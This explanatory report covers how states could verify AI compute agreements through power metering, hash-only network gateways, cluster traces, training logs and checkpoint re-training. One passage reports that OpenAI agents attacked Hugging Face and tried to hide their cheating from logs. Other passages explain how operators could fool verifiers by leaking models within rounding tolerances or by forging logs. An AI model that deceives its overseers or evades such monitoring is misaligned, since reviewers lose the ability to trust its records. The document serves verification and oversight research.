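The heat and size of a large data centre are the closest equivalent to a seismic wave, which the host country cannot keep inside its borders. Several states can observe them with their own satellites and analyse the images independently. But unlike a seismic wave, which shows that something happened at a particular second, a satellite image mostly shows what a site could do.

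The regular fluctuations in power draw that distinguish training from inference can be measured only on the power cables. Transformers and energy storage can weaken the signal along the way, and other loads can mask it. A state can also prevent the measurement by refusing access to the cables.

Comparing meters at different points in a data centre could expose some false readings, much as distant stations can expose a false seismic recording. The power used by all the racks, plus cooling and losses, has to equal the site's total, which has to match the supply from the grid and any generators or batteries. An operator who tampered with one meter would have to make the others agree. The comparison would not reveal an undeclared second building with its own generators.

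## Network traffic recorded as hashes

Power and heat measurements show how hard a data centre is working, but not which model its chips are running or for what purpose. The data entering and leaving the site reveal much more, because people send almost all their instructions to the chips and receive the results over a network. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, argues that a verifier who could capture and screen this traffic perfectly would not need to monitor the connections inside the site.

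### What crosses the boundary

At a site that runs a chatbot, most of the traffic across the boundary is customers' prompts and the model's answers. The rest includes commands from the operator's engineers, diagnostics, downloads of software and training data, and any model copied in or out. The chips exchange far more data with one another and with the site's storage, but that data can stay inside the building.

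A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many services send each token as soon as it is ready, wrapped in about 200 bytes of labels. Cankaya estimates that even with this overhead, a unit of 256 H100 or H200 chips would send out less than one gigabit per second, which a cheap network card can handle. A site with 200,000 such chips would send out about 600 gigabits per second.

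An operator could not hand this traffic to a rival state. The prompts contain private conversations, business documents and code, and perhaps government secrets if officials use the service. The answers are sensitive too, because a competitor with enough of them could train a model to imitate the operator's. Removing the text would protect these secrets but also remove the evidence of how people used the model.

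That evidence matters if an agreement restricts more than the amount of computation. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives examples of rules that states might adopt, such as allowing only approved models or banning covert influence campaigns. The total number of operations would be little help in determining whether anyone had broken such rules.

### A gateway that releases only hashes

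Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording all the traffic without showing it to the verifier. Their design places a gateway on every data cable between the site and the outside world. It works as follows:

1. A request arrives, and the operator's equipment removes the encryption that protected it on the internet. The request then passes through the gateway on its way to the chips. The answer takes the same route in reverse.
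2. The gateway overwrites the free fields. Data travel in packets, and each packet has a header with addresses and other bookkeeping. The sending computer can choose some of the numbers in the header freely, so an operator could misuse them to smuggle information out. The gateway replaces these numbers and sends the packets on according to a fixed schedule. It also keeps a table of the original numbers so that replies still reach the right computer.
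3. The gateway hashes the content of the packets, usually several at a time. It leaves out the headers.
4. It sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. The operator gets a copy. Each side notes when a hash arrives and stores it.
5. The operator keeps the original content, along with an index of which prompts and answers went into each hash.
6. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes as a challenge. The operator has to supply the matching originals to a separate secure facility, which recalculates the hashes and repeats the computation to see whether the declared model gives the same answers.

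The index matters because a hash can begin or end in the middle of an answer. Suppose each packet carries one token and the gateway hashes 150 packets at a time. One customer gets an answer of 120 tokens and the next gets one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the other 40 tokens go into the next hash. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator has to find both prompts and both answers. It cannot edit an embarrassing answer beforehand, because the hash would no longer match.

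### How each side checks the gateway

The gateway handles the operator's secrets and the verifier depends on its hashes, so both sides have reason to worry about who built it, as they do with an information barrier for warheads. Baker and colleagues proposed that both sides vet the devices that intercept network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid relying on such vetting, because an attacker can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that inspectors may miss and nobody can repair afterwards. According to Cankaya's system overview, arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

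The new design relies on passive optical splitters instead. The simplest kind consists of two fibres with their glass cores fused together, so light entering one divides between two outputs. A splitter contains no electronics or software, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. One splitter sits on the fibre that carries the hashes and gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator has the original traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself and would notice any extra data. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep the operator from interfering with the verifier's copy.

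The operator might still suspect that the verifier's hash processor was hiding a signal in the light itself. The hashes therefore pass through a device that the operator controls, which retransmits them with its own timing. This device could change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's processor, which can compare it with the original hashes.

The numbers that the gateway writes into the free fields need a different solution. If they followed a fixed rule, both sides could easily check them, but so could a hacker who wanted to predict them and hijack a customer's connection. If one side chose them, it could use them to pass on information. Cankaya and colleagues therefore have the two sides produce the numbers through a joint coin flip:

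- Each side generates a random number on its own device and gives the other side a hash of it.
- Once both have received a hash, they reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
- They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits are the same and 1 where they differ.

If the operator's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. The operator committed to 1011 before it knew the other number, so it could not steer the result, and neither could the verifier. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. In practice, the numbers would have to be much longer, because anyone could work out a four-bit number from its hash by hashing all 16 possibilities. The two sides can prepare the numbers in advance. The gateway uses them in a fixed order, so both sides can check through splitters that it has used the right ones.

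Neither side then has to trust a processor that the other side supplied, but each still has to trust its own processors, as well as the splitters, the isolators and the wiring between them.

### What the design leaves out

The hashes cover all the traffic only if the gateways are the only way in and out of the site. Ruling out other cables and hidden transmitters requires guards, sensors and inspections. Cankaya and colleagues assume this physical monitoring but do not design it.

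They intend the gateway to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed, and do not claim that it prevents the work itself. An operator could load training data onto the site and train a forbidden model there without sending any traffic across the boundary during training. The verifier would have a better chance of noticing once somebody copied the model out or used it to answer customers, since the declared model would not reproduce those answers. The gateway is therefore better suited to checking which models an operator deploys than to enforcing a ban on training.

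Measuring traffic inside the site would help with monitoring training, but it is harder. In a note on network taps, Cankaya estimates that tapping the connections to storage would cost 0.3% to 0.5% as much as the data centre, and tapping the optical connections between chips 0.2% to 1.5%. The traffic between chips is so heavy that a verifier could probably record only random samples of it. Some of it also travels over copper cables inside the racks, and splitters do not work on those cables.

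A site that the verifier does not know about has no gateway. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the system overview, opens with this objection. The reply accepts the objection and treats hidden sites as a separate problem that needs a mostly political solution.

The most serious technical weakness is in step 6. When a facility repeats a computation, small differences in rounding can change the answer, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches. An operator could exploit that tolerance to leak data. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculate, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect to reduce this leakage by requiring the operator to log enough detail for the facility to reproduce each answer exactly. A parallel proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*,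 accepts some uncertainty and measures it. The better a permitted computation predicts an answer, the less hidden data the answer can carry.

Nobody has built the complete gateway. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. The parts are more mature. Other researchers have built devices that clean up packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of network taps to keep timestamped records of trading. But nobody has tested the parts together against a state trying to defeat them.

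### Storage and cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Over a year, that comes to

100,000 × 2,000 × 31,536,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens.

They assume the least efficient case, in which every token travels in its own packet and gets its own hash.

| Who stores it | What they store | Size per token | Total for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
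| Verifier | Hashes | 32 bytes | 200 petabytes |
| Operator | Original answers with their labels | 200 bytes | 1,260 petabytes |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The operator would need about 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each, which together would cost roughly €22.5 million at early 2026 prices. This is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, although it covers only the drives and a single copy of the data. Prompts would add relatively little, because they do not need a separate wrapper for every token.

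Hashing 100 packets together would reduce the verifier's share to 2 petabytes. Larger groups would reduce it further, but the facility would have to repeat more work to answer each challenge. If a single hash covered a whole month, checking it would require the facility to repeat that month's work.

The gateway hardware is cheap by comparison. Cankaya calculates that about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers would be enough for a site with 200,000 AI chips, even with 100 times the expected traffic. They would cost $885,000, or around 0.01% of the price of Colossus 1, a large xAI data centre.

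The duty to keep everything may be a bigger obstacle than the price. The operator would have to store customers' conversations for as long as the agreement required, even those that customers wanted deleted. Cankaya acknowledges that whether this is legal depends on the case. The archive would also be an attractive target for hackers.

### Whether the hashes are raw data

The hashes pass two of the three tests for a raw record. Their processing is known and fixed if both sides agree in advance on the hash function and the number of packets per hash. The verifier can also check their origin and completeness if the physical monitoring works. The verifier would notice if an operator disconnected a gateway, because the flow of hashes would be interrupted.

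The recipient cannot use the hashes to test rival explanations of the traffic. A hash of a cooking question looks just like a hash of part of a forbidden model. Cankaya notes that the hashes do not even reveal what type of content they cover. Until the operator discloses the original traffic, others can analyse only its volume.

This is also why an operator could give the hashes to almost anyone. Several rival states could store the same list, and each could later check that the content the operator disclosed was what it had originally recorded. The amount of traffic would still reveal roughly how busy the service was, which competitors might like to know.

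Each hash must also cover enough text, because a recipient can guess the content and check whether its hash matches. If each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the recipient would have only about 200,000 possibilities to try. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess meaningful text of up to six tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time. Hashing 100 packets together would also solve the problem.

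The verifier would not receive raw data even if the originals were opened, because they go to the secure facility, which releases only a conclusion. The verifier could ask the facility to examine old records with better software, but only if the operator approved the software and still had the originals.

The operator could label the hashes, for example by stating that one series belongs to an answer and the next to a file download. The verifier could then concentrate its challenges on the kinds of traffic that worry it most. These labels are only claims, but the facility can check them whenever it opens a record.

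### Opening records at random

Call a record false if the operator cannot produce the original, or if the declared work does not explain it. Suppose a fraction f of all records is false and the verifier opens k of them at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − f of being genuine, so the probability that all k are genuine is (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

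1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier opens 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Cankaya gives these figures for other cases:

| Records opened | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

To have a 95% chance of detection, the verifier needs to open roughly 3 ÷ f records, where f is the fraction of records that are false. This number does not depend on the total number of records, so 300 openings are about as informative for a huge site as for a small one. The calculation assumes that the facility recognises every false record it opens and that the operator cannot predict which records will be chosen. The hashes are also necessary, because without them the operator could wait for the challenge and then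 write a suitable record.

Random challenges work well against violations that involve a noticeable share of the traffic, but less well against a single event. Suppose somebody copies a forbidden one-terabyte model out of the site once in a year. The model would be about one part in 1.26 million of the 1,260 petabytes that leave the site that year, so the verifier would have to open some 3.8 million records for a 95% chance of finding any of it. This is about 10,000 a day, which might be possible, since Cankaya expects an automated facility to screen millions of pieces of work daily. Labels would help little, because an operator hiding a model would label it as something else.

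The operator might eventually be able to respond to some challenges without opening the originals, by giving a zero-knowledge proof that the declared model produced the answer. Such proofs are slow, each taking one chip about 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and that if all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips for the same assurance.

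By the same formula, honest operators would also fail some challenges. If hardware faults and software errors spoiled 0.1% of their records, a verifier that opened 300 records every week would find at least one bad record in about 13 weeks of the year. The verifier could not tell from a failed challenge alone whether the cause was cheating or a damaged hard drive. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but that dismissing every fault would give cheats a ready excuse. Before the agreement took effect, the parties would therefore need to measure the normal error rate and decide how many failures should lead to an investigation.

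## Training logs and cluster records

When a challenge fails, the verifier will want to know what the chips were supposed to be doing at that moment. Operators keep two kinds of record that could help. The log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, lists every job on the site, with the number of chips it requested, when it started and ended, and whether it finished. A training log covers a single run and records its settings, restarts, data mixture (the shares of web pages, code and other material) and loss curve, which shows how the model's prediction errors shrink during training.

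### What each log can show

The scheduler's log is the natural basis for the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) suggests what a verifier would find in one. It covers six months at Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data centre with 4,704 Nvidia A100 chips. On one of Acme's two clusters, pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, accounted for 3.2% of the jobs but 94.0% of the chip time. Evaluations of models made up 92.9% of the jobs and used 0.8% of the chip time. A verifier could therefore concentrate on a few large jobs, unless the operator split up its runs to avoid attention.

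The verifier could not ignore failed jobs. About 40% of the jobs at Acme failed, and completed jobs used only 20% to 30% of the chips' resources. Most of the rest went to crashed or cancelled jobs, so an operator could plausibly describe a secret run as one of these.

With the training log, a verifier can calculate how much computation a run should have needed. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Suppose a log shows a model with 70 billion weights and 500,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, or 2 trillion tokens in total:

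6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 24,300 days for this computation. If the scheduler's log assigns 2,000 chips to the run for 30 days, or 60,000 chip-days, then either the chips ran at only 16% of their rated speed or they also did other work. The verifier needs both logs to notice the discrepancy.

A competitor could learn much the same from the scheduler's log as from chip telemetry for the whole site, such as the number of chips and the timing of large runs. They could use the training log almost as a recipe, because it shows which settings worked and which failed, and the failures are expensive to discover independently.

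### How Google made a cluster trace safe to publish

In November 2011, Google published a trace, a record of the jobs on a cluster and the resources they used. The trace covers 29 days on about 12,500 machines, according to *ClusterData2011 2* (Wilkes and Reiss). These machines ran Google's own services long before today's AI models existed, but the company wanted to protect much the same information as an AI developer would. *Obfuscatory obscanturism* (Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein) lists unreleased products, the size of the whole fleet and the exact hardware. One concern was that a competitor who knew which components Google had to buy could bid up the price.

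Google began by choosing what to leave out. It released only one cluster, so nobody could work out the size of the fleet. It picked an older cluster without unusual hardware, where no especially sensitive service, such as ad serving, dominated the work. It then changed much of what remained:

- **Names.** Google replaced the names of jobs and users with hashes that depend on a secret key. Without the key, anyone could have hashed "gmail" and looked for a match. A name always gets the same hash within a column, so researchers could still see that one user had submitted 500 jobs.
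- **Versions.** Google sorted the values and numbered them. If machines ran versions 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0 of a program, the trace calls them 1, 2 and 3.
- **Sizes.** Google divided each machine's memory by the largest amount in the trace, so the largest became 1.0, and rounded the results. It did the same for processing capacity.

Google left a few measurements unchanged, such as processor cycles per instruction, because changing them would have made them useless.

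The trace was meant for research on scheduling, and for that purpose it kept most of what mattered. A verifier that wanted to check a compute threshold would have lost much more:

| What Google did | What researchers could no longer find out | What a verifier would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Released one cluster | The size and make-up of the fleet | Any assurance about the other clusters |
| Hashed names | What a job was for | The declared purpose, which it would want to test |
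| Numbered versions | The exact hardware and software | The speed of each machine |
| Rescaled sizes | Actual amounts of memory and processing | The total number of operations |
| Left out links between jobs | Which jobs waited for others to finish | An easy way to recognise one run split into many jobs |

Some of these losses also troubled researchers. If the load on a service rose every afternoon, they couldn't tell whether the cause was its users or an automatic job peculiar to Google. *AGOCS* (2025), which presents a simulator based on the trace, also found about 70 jobs with no information about their tasks. Such gaps hardly affect a simulation, but one missing job could be the violation a verifier is looking for. Google later published a larger trace, recorded on eight clusters in May 2019. According to *A Deep Dive into the Google Cluster Workload Traces* (2023), Google again transformed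 some attributes to conceal how its systems are built.

### Recovering what Google hid

Reiss and colleagues expected the rescaling to fail to hide actual processor use. Programs often keep exactly one processor core fully busy, so a chart of the measurements has a spike at the value for one core. If the spike is at 0.03125, the largest machine must have 1 ÷ 0.03125 = 32 cores, and anyone can convert the rest of the column to cores. In Google's data, the spike was still visible after rounding to the nearest fifth of a core.

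The researchers considered several remedies and found problems with each. Google could have distorted the scale unevenly, but a machine's total use is the sum of its tasks' use, and enough such sums would reveal the distortion. It could have added random noise, but analysts could remove it by averaging similar tasks. Averaging each task over a longer period would have flattened the spike, but also the bursts of activity that interest researchers.

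Rescaling would probably hide even less in an AI cluster, where jobs usually occupy whole chips. The smallest common request would be one chip, which would reveal the scale.

Timestamps can also identify a job. If a service with a hashed name failed during a publicised Gmail outage, it was probably Gmail. A company can hide the date by shifting all the timestamps, but Google's page for the 2011 trace gives its start as 7 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 1 May.

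Before releasing the trace, Google compared it with a second internal source. The comparison exposed bugs in the code that transformed the data and in Google's monitoring, some of which outsiders might never have found. A rival state that received only the transformed trace might miss such bugs too, and would also have to wonder whether an error was deliberate.

Reiss and colleagues also discuss differential privacy, in which the owner keeps the data and answers questions about them, adding enough noise that no single record noticeably affects any answer. For AI monitoring, this would protect mostly the wrong information, because it would tend to hide a single large job, which the verifier is looking for, while leaving totals such as fleet size fairly accurate.

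### Alibaba's trace of an AI cluster

A recent trace from the Chinese company Alibaba reflects similar choices. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of work on 155,410 chips that 81 of the company's departments share. The trace includes the type of job, the kind of model and how busy the chips were, so it is much more informative about AI than Google's.

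Alibaba sorted jobs into just two priority classes to make the data less sensitive, and gave every chip from a maker other than Nvidia a code name, such as XPU-A. The coded chips make up about 60% of the fleet, and a verifier who doesn't know how fast they are can't convert their hours into operations. But the paper says XPU-A initially ran generative AI at 80% of the performance of Nvidia's H20, so an analyst could reasonably guess that chip's speed.

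The trace also omits the pretraining of the largest foundation models, which typically takes place on separate clusters. The biggest generative AI job it does include used over 2,000 chips and somewhat more than 800,000 chip-hours. Even if they had all been H100s at full speed, that would come to about

800,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

or less than a third of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The runs that an agreement with a similar threshold would cover are therefore probably in the part that Alibaba left out.

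Outsiders can still infer facts that the trace does not record. It contains no power readings, but Meiyi Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, estimated the fleet's power draw from the type of each chip, how busy it was and published power figures. The estimated draw averaged about 56 MW, with a plausible range of 46 to 69 MW, and grew 39% between the first and last weeks. The calculation is a good example of independent analysis, and its results would also be useful to a competitor.

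The same study ran into gaps in the trace that could have misled a verifier. Only 47% of 77.8 million job executions had a matching record of how long the job had waited. The scheduler's behaviour seemed to change around day 108, but the share of executions with a matching record jumped at the same time. Li concluded that the coverage had changed, not necessarily Alibaba's policy, and excluded the earlier period from this part of the analysis. The trace also numbers its days instead of giving dates, so Li could not compare the load with the weather.

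### Public logs of training runs

Developers of open models have published records of individual runs too. *OPT* (2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 A100s. Meta also released the team's logbook. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team took more than 100 servers out of use. At times the loss diverged, meaning the model's errors grew instead of shrinking. The team then went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights.

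Other researchers have used this record as evidence about large training runs in general. *Interactive Training* (2025) cites it to show how much they depend on human intervention. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) combines it with reports on Google's PaLM, whose loss spiked about 20 times, to argue that training from scratch routinely diverges. But experience varies between runs. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two chip failures a week and a single loss spike for a model about the size of Meta's, while *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week on 480 chips.

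These logs would help a verifier judge whether an operator's explanations for lost time are plausible. A run like OPT-175B, with some 105 restarts, could appear in a scheduler's log as more than 100 separate jobs, and the verifier would need the training log to connect them. If each restart had taken two hours, the interruptions would have used 210 of the roughly 1,440 hours in two months, or about 15%. An operator could exaggerate such losses and use the time for hidden work, so it would be useful to know how much time honest operators lose.

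Some recent models have been released with their training data and recipe. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) names OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as examples. Anyone can examine the data mixture or, with enough chips, train a similar model. But small differences in rounding make a second run end with slightly different weights, so nobody can confirm exactly that the published recipe produced the published model. A developer could have added a few data points that give the model a hidden behaviour and left them out of the release. Donaghy and colleagues designed their own model so that others can repeat its training steps exactly.

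A developer can also publish the size of its training data without the content. *RL in the Wild* (2025) describes records of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. To protect internal datasets, the records list the length of each input instead of its text, along with the output length, training step and task category. A verifier could use the lengths to estimate how much computation the training took, but would have to take the category on trust because it could not read the tasks.

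Developers of closed models have a strong commercial reason not to publish their training logs, which would give competitors many performance targets at once. Reiss and colleagues recall that Google once announced that its software had completed a standard sorting test in 68 seconds. A year later, Yahoo's engineers had roughly matched that time.

An operator may also need other people's consent to publish its records. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 chips in a South Korean government project, but contracts and confidentiality prevent the release of the operational data. Operators can keep detailed records even on large clusters, so a lack of records is not the obstacle to publishing. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a monitoring system that has run for over six months on a cluster with more than 10,000 chips. The system condenses detailed recordings into summaries of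 a few kilobytes, keeps the full recordings too, and reduces performance by less than 2%.

### Complete logs can be false

The operator controls the software that writes all these logs, so it can invent a job, change a label or run a second scheduler whose jobs never appear in the first one's log. Even a signed log without gaps may describe work that never took place. In Alibaba's trace, users labeled the type of each job they submitted, so a label could be wrong without the company knowing.

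An operator could also pass on a false log without knowing it. Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* reports that OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but failed to affect the final logs that human reviewers saw.

If the operator has to hand over a hash of its logs every day, it must commit to one version of events before it knows what the verifier will ask. The verifier can then compare the logs with measurements from outside the chips. For example, if the log lists 2,000 chips as out of service between 3 and 5 a.m., a power meter should show a drop.

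Comparing the log with power readings works well for catching an operator that understates how busy its site was, but less well for catching one that misstates what the site was doing. An operator can read its own power meter and invent a training run that matches the readings, with the right number of chips and a restart at every dip. To detect this, the verifier would need checkpoints to test whether the declared run really produces the declared model.

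### What developers have to report

Scher and Thiergart cite two sets of rules that focus on the size of a training run, the EU AI Act and US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A notice that a run has crossed a threshold is a verdict, the fourth level of record. The total number of operations is a reduced record, the third level. The developer calculates this total from its own logs, and a regulator that receives only the total cannot tell whether the developer left out a failed attempt or a second stage of training.

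Reports of accidents depend even more on the company. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, who complains that reporting such incidents is still voluntary. He supports bills that would, among other things, create independent oversight.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate at its offices for a few days. It set the terms and limited the investigation to a single week, although the agents had been active for two months. METR then published a 91-page report and OpenAI a 38-page one. The investigators could examine records inside the company, but everyone else received mainly conclusions and selected details, which belong to the third and fourth levels. The investigators used AI models similar to the ones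 under investigation to help analyse the records, and METR's chief scientist said this analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to give outside experts much broader access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then test their own explanations of what went wrong. A rival government would still have to rely on the experts' conclusions unless it could send its own people or obtain the same records.

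## Model checkpoints

A working model is harder to fake than a log, which an operator can invent to match its power readings. A verifier with a full checkpoint can run the saved model, measure what it can do and look for abilities that the operator did not declare. If the verifier also has earlier checkpoints, the training data and the settings, it can repeat parts of the run and check whether they lead to the declared model.

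Model checkpoints are the hardest records to share. Even a model with 70 billion weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with a copy can use the model without paying for the training, and the operator cannot take the copy back. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that would supply training data and check how developers used it, warns that commercial concerns may make developers hesitant to reveal their weights. States would also have military reasons to hesitate.

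Redacting a checkpoint does little to protect it, whereas an operator can hide one column of a log and leave the rest useful. Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits often leaves a model that works nearly as well, and removing enough weights to disable the model would also stop the verifier from testing it.

### Traces of the training data

Weights also disclose something about the text that produced them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the data into 18 segments. For each text they calculated a memorisation score:

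score = average prediction error on unseen text − prediction error on this text

If the model's error is 3.3 on unseen text and 3.1 on a particular article, the article's score is 0.2. On average, a segment's score was highest at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on it, then gradually fell. The researchers could see such patterns by sampling only 1% of the training data.

A recipient who already has a collection of texts can use a series of checkpoints to estimate whether the operator trained on it, and roughly when. This test cannot recover text the recipient has never seen, but it could confirm a suspicion, for example that a developer had used another company's private documents.

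### Shavit's scheme, step by step

Shavit tries to use the weights as evidence without showing them to the verifier. Each chip in a large training run holds only a piece of the model, called a shard. The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the shard to the operator's storage. If the operator knew the moment in advance, it could swap in other weights.
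2. The firmware hashes the shard. It either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can change, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The operator keeps a training transcript of each run. The transcript contains the settings, the random numbers, the data in the order of use and regular checkpoints of the whole model.
4. The operator reports the chips' hashes, along with hashes of the transcripts that are supposed to explain them.
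5. The verifier picks chips at random and inspects them, either on site or at a neutral location. It checks their serial numbers, reads the logged hashes and looks for tampering.
6. The verifier chooses parts of the transcripts to test, and the operator supplies the originals to a mutually trusted data centre. The facility checks them against the hashes, starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow and compares the result with the logged shard.
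7. The facility reports a pass or a fail. It can also examine a sample of the training data or test the final model, to see whether the run obeyed the rules.

| Party | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Operator | Everything in the transcript |
| Chip firmware | The shard in that chip's memory |
| Mutually trusted data centre | The originals of the parts under test |
| Verifier | Hashes, the inspected chips, the results and possibly the distances between checkpoints |

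A single checkpoint shard would be useless to a competitor, but it contains millions or billions of numbers that anyone submitting a false transcript would have to explain.

The verifier does not have to inspect every chip. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, and a run performs another 10²⁵ operations in the 30 days after it crosses the agreed threshold. Only hashes from this later period count as evidence, because the operator could have stopped at the threshold. At their full rated speed, about 3,900 chips could do the work, or 3.9% of the site. If each chip logs a hash every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have logged at least one during the month. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is then

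0.039 × 0.95 ≈ 3.7%,

and 62 inspections give a 90% chance of finding some. At a more realistic speed, the run would occupy more chips and be easier to find.

Shavit estimates that catching runs of this size worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The 20.2 million leading AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* counts today would require about twice as many inspectors as 10 million chips.

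An operator with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its firmware protections, and the inspections are meant to find the physical damage this leaves. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so Shavit expects that some chips will have to be exempt from logging until somebody solves this problem.

The larger difficulty is proving that a transcript is authentic. A state that wants to hide a forbidden run might spend more on a false transcript than the run cost. Shavit leaves finding a secure and efficient test to future research.

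### Repeating part of a run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method in step 6 for disputes over who owns a model. A thief may have the final weights, but only the developer should have a record of how training reached them. The verifier starts from one saved checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. To save computation, it repeats only the stretches between checkpoints where the weights changed most in each pass through the data, because a forger's shortcuts are most likely to show there.

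The repeated weights never match exactly, so the verifier needs a tolerance. Jia and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of weights as the square root of the sum of their squared differences. For comparison, they used the distance between two models that had started from different random weights and seen the data in a different order. They then repeated the training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with the original starting weights and data order:

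| What they repeated | Largest error, as a share of the distance between unrelated models |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.1% |
| The whole run of 78,000 steps | 95.5% |
| The whole run, with software settings that reduce randomness | 56.9% |

A verifier that repeated the whole run would therefore get a model almost as far from the original as from an unrelated one. The verifier has to repeat the run in shorter segments and set the tolerance above the error of an honest repetition but well below the distance between unrelated models. One checkpoint per pass through the data was enough for this classifier.

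The training log in the previous section was for a run with 70 billion weights and 500,000 steps. A checkpoint every 1,000 steps would make 500 checkpoints, or 70 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The total would be higher because resuming training also requires the optimiser's state, the running averages that help determine each update. Repeating the 1,000 steps between two checkpoints would take 100 H100s about half a day. If the verifier repeated five of these 500 segments, chosen at random, it would use 1% of the original computation. But if the operator had cheated in only five segments, the verifier would have about a 5% chance of picking at least one of them.

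*SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training runs, reduces the storage needed for checkpoints. The developer publishes a single hash for all the checkpoints from each pass through the data and keeps only the segments that the verifier later draws for checking. This suits a check that both sides plan in advance, but if a rival state became suspicious a year later, most of the evidence would be gone.

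Proof-of-Learning has a more serious weakness. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found false records that pass the check and take few resources to produce. It adds that fully fixing the problem requires a better understanding of how training algorithms behave.

### Checking the declared data

Choi and colleagues wanted to know which data a model had learned from, and to catch operators who cheat even when cheating costs more than an honest run. Their verifier also reruns segments of training, but it has two other tools as well.

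One test, the memorisation score, takes much less computation than training, so the verifier can test every segment and then repeat the training only for suspicious ones. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier repeats.

The other is a rule that the operator must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing even one data point then gives different starting weights and a completely different order. This makes it very hard to finish a forbidden run and then find a harmless dataset that would have led to the same final weights.

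When the verifier repeats a segment, the error is

distance between the repeated and reported checkpoints ÷ average distance that the two moved from the previous checkpoint.

If both moved 10 units and ended up 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. The acceptable error depends on how many honest operators the verifier is willing to wrongly suspect.

The researchers tried several kinds of false transcript on GPT-2:

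| False claim | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Parts of two runs are one run | A jump in the weights and no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints came from training | No memory of the declared data |
| The operator used no other data | Repeating the segment |
| The model trained on all the declared data | Too little memory of that data |

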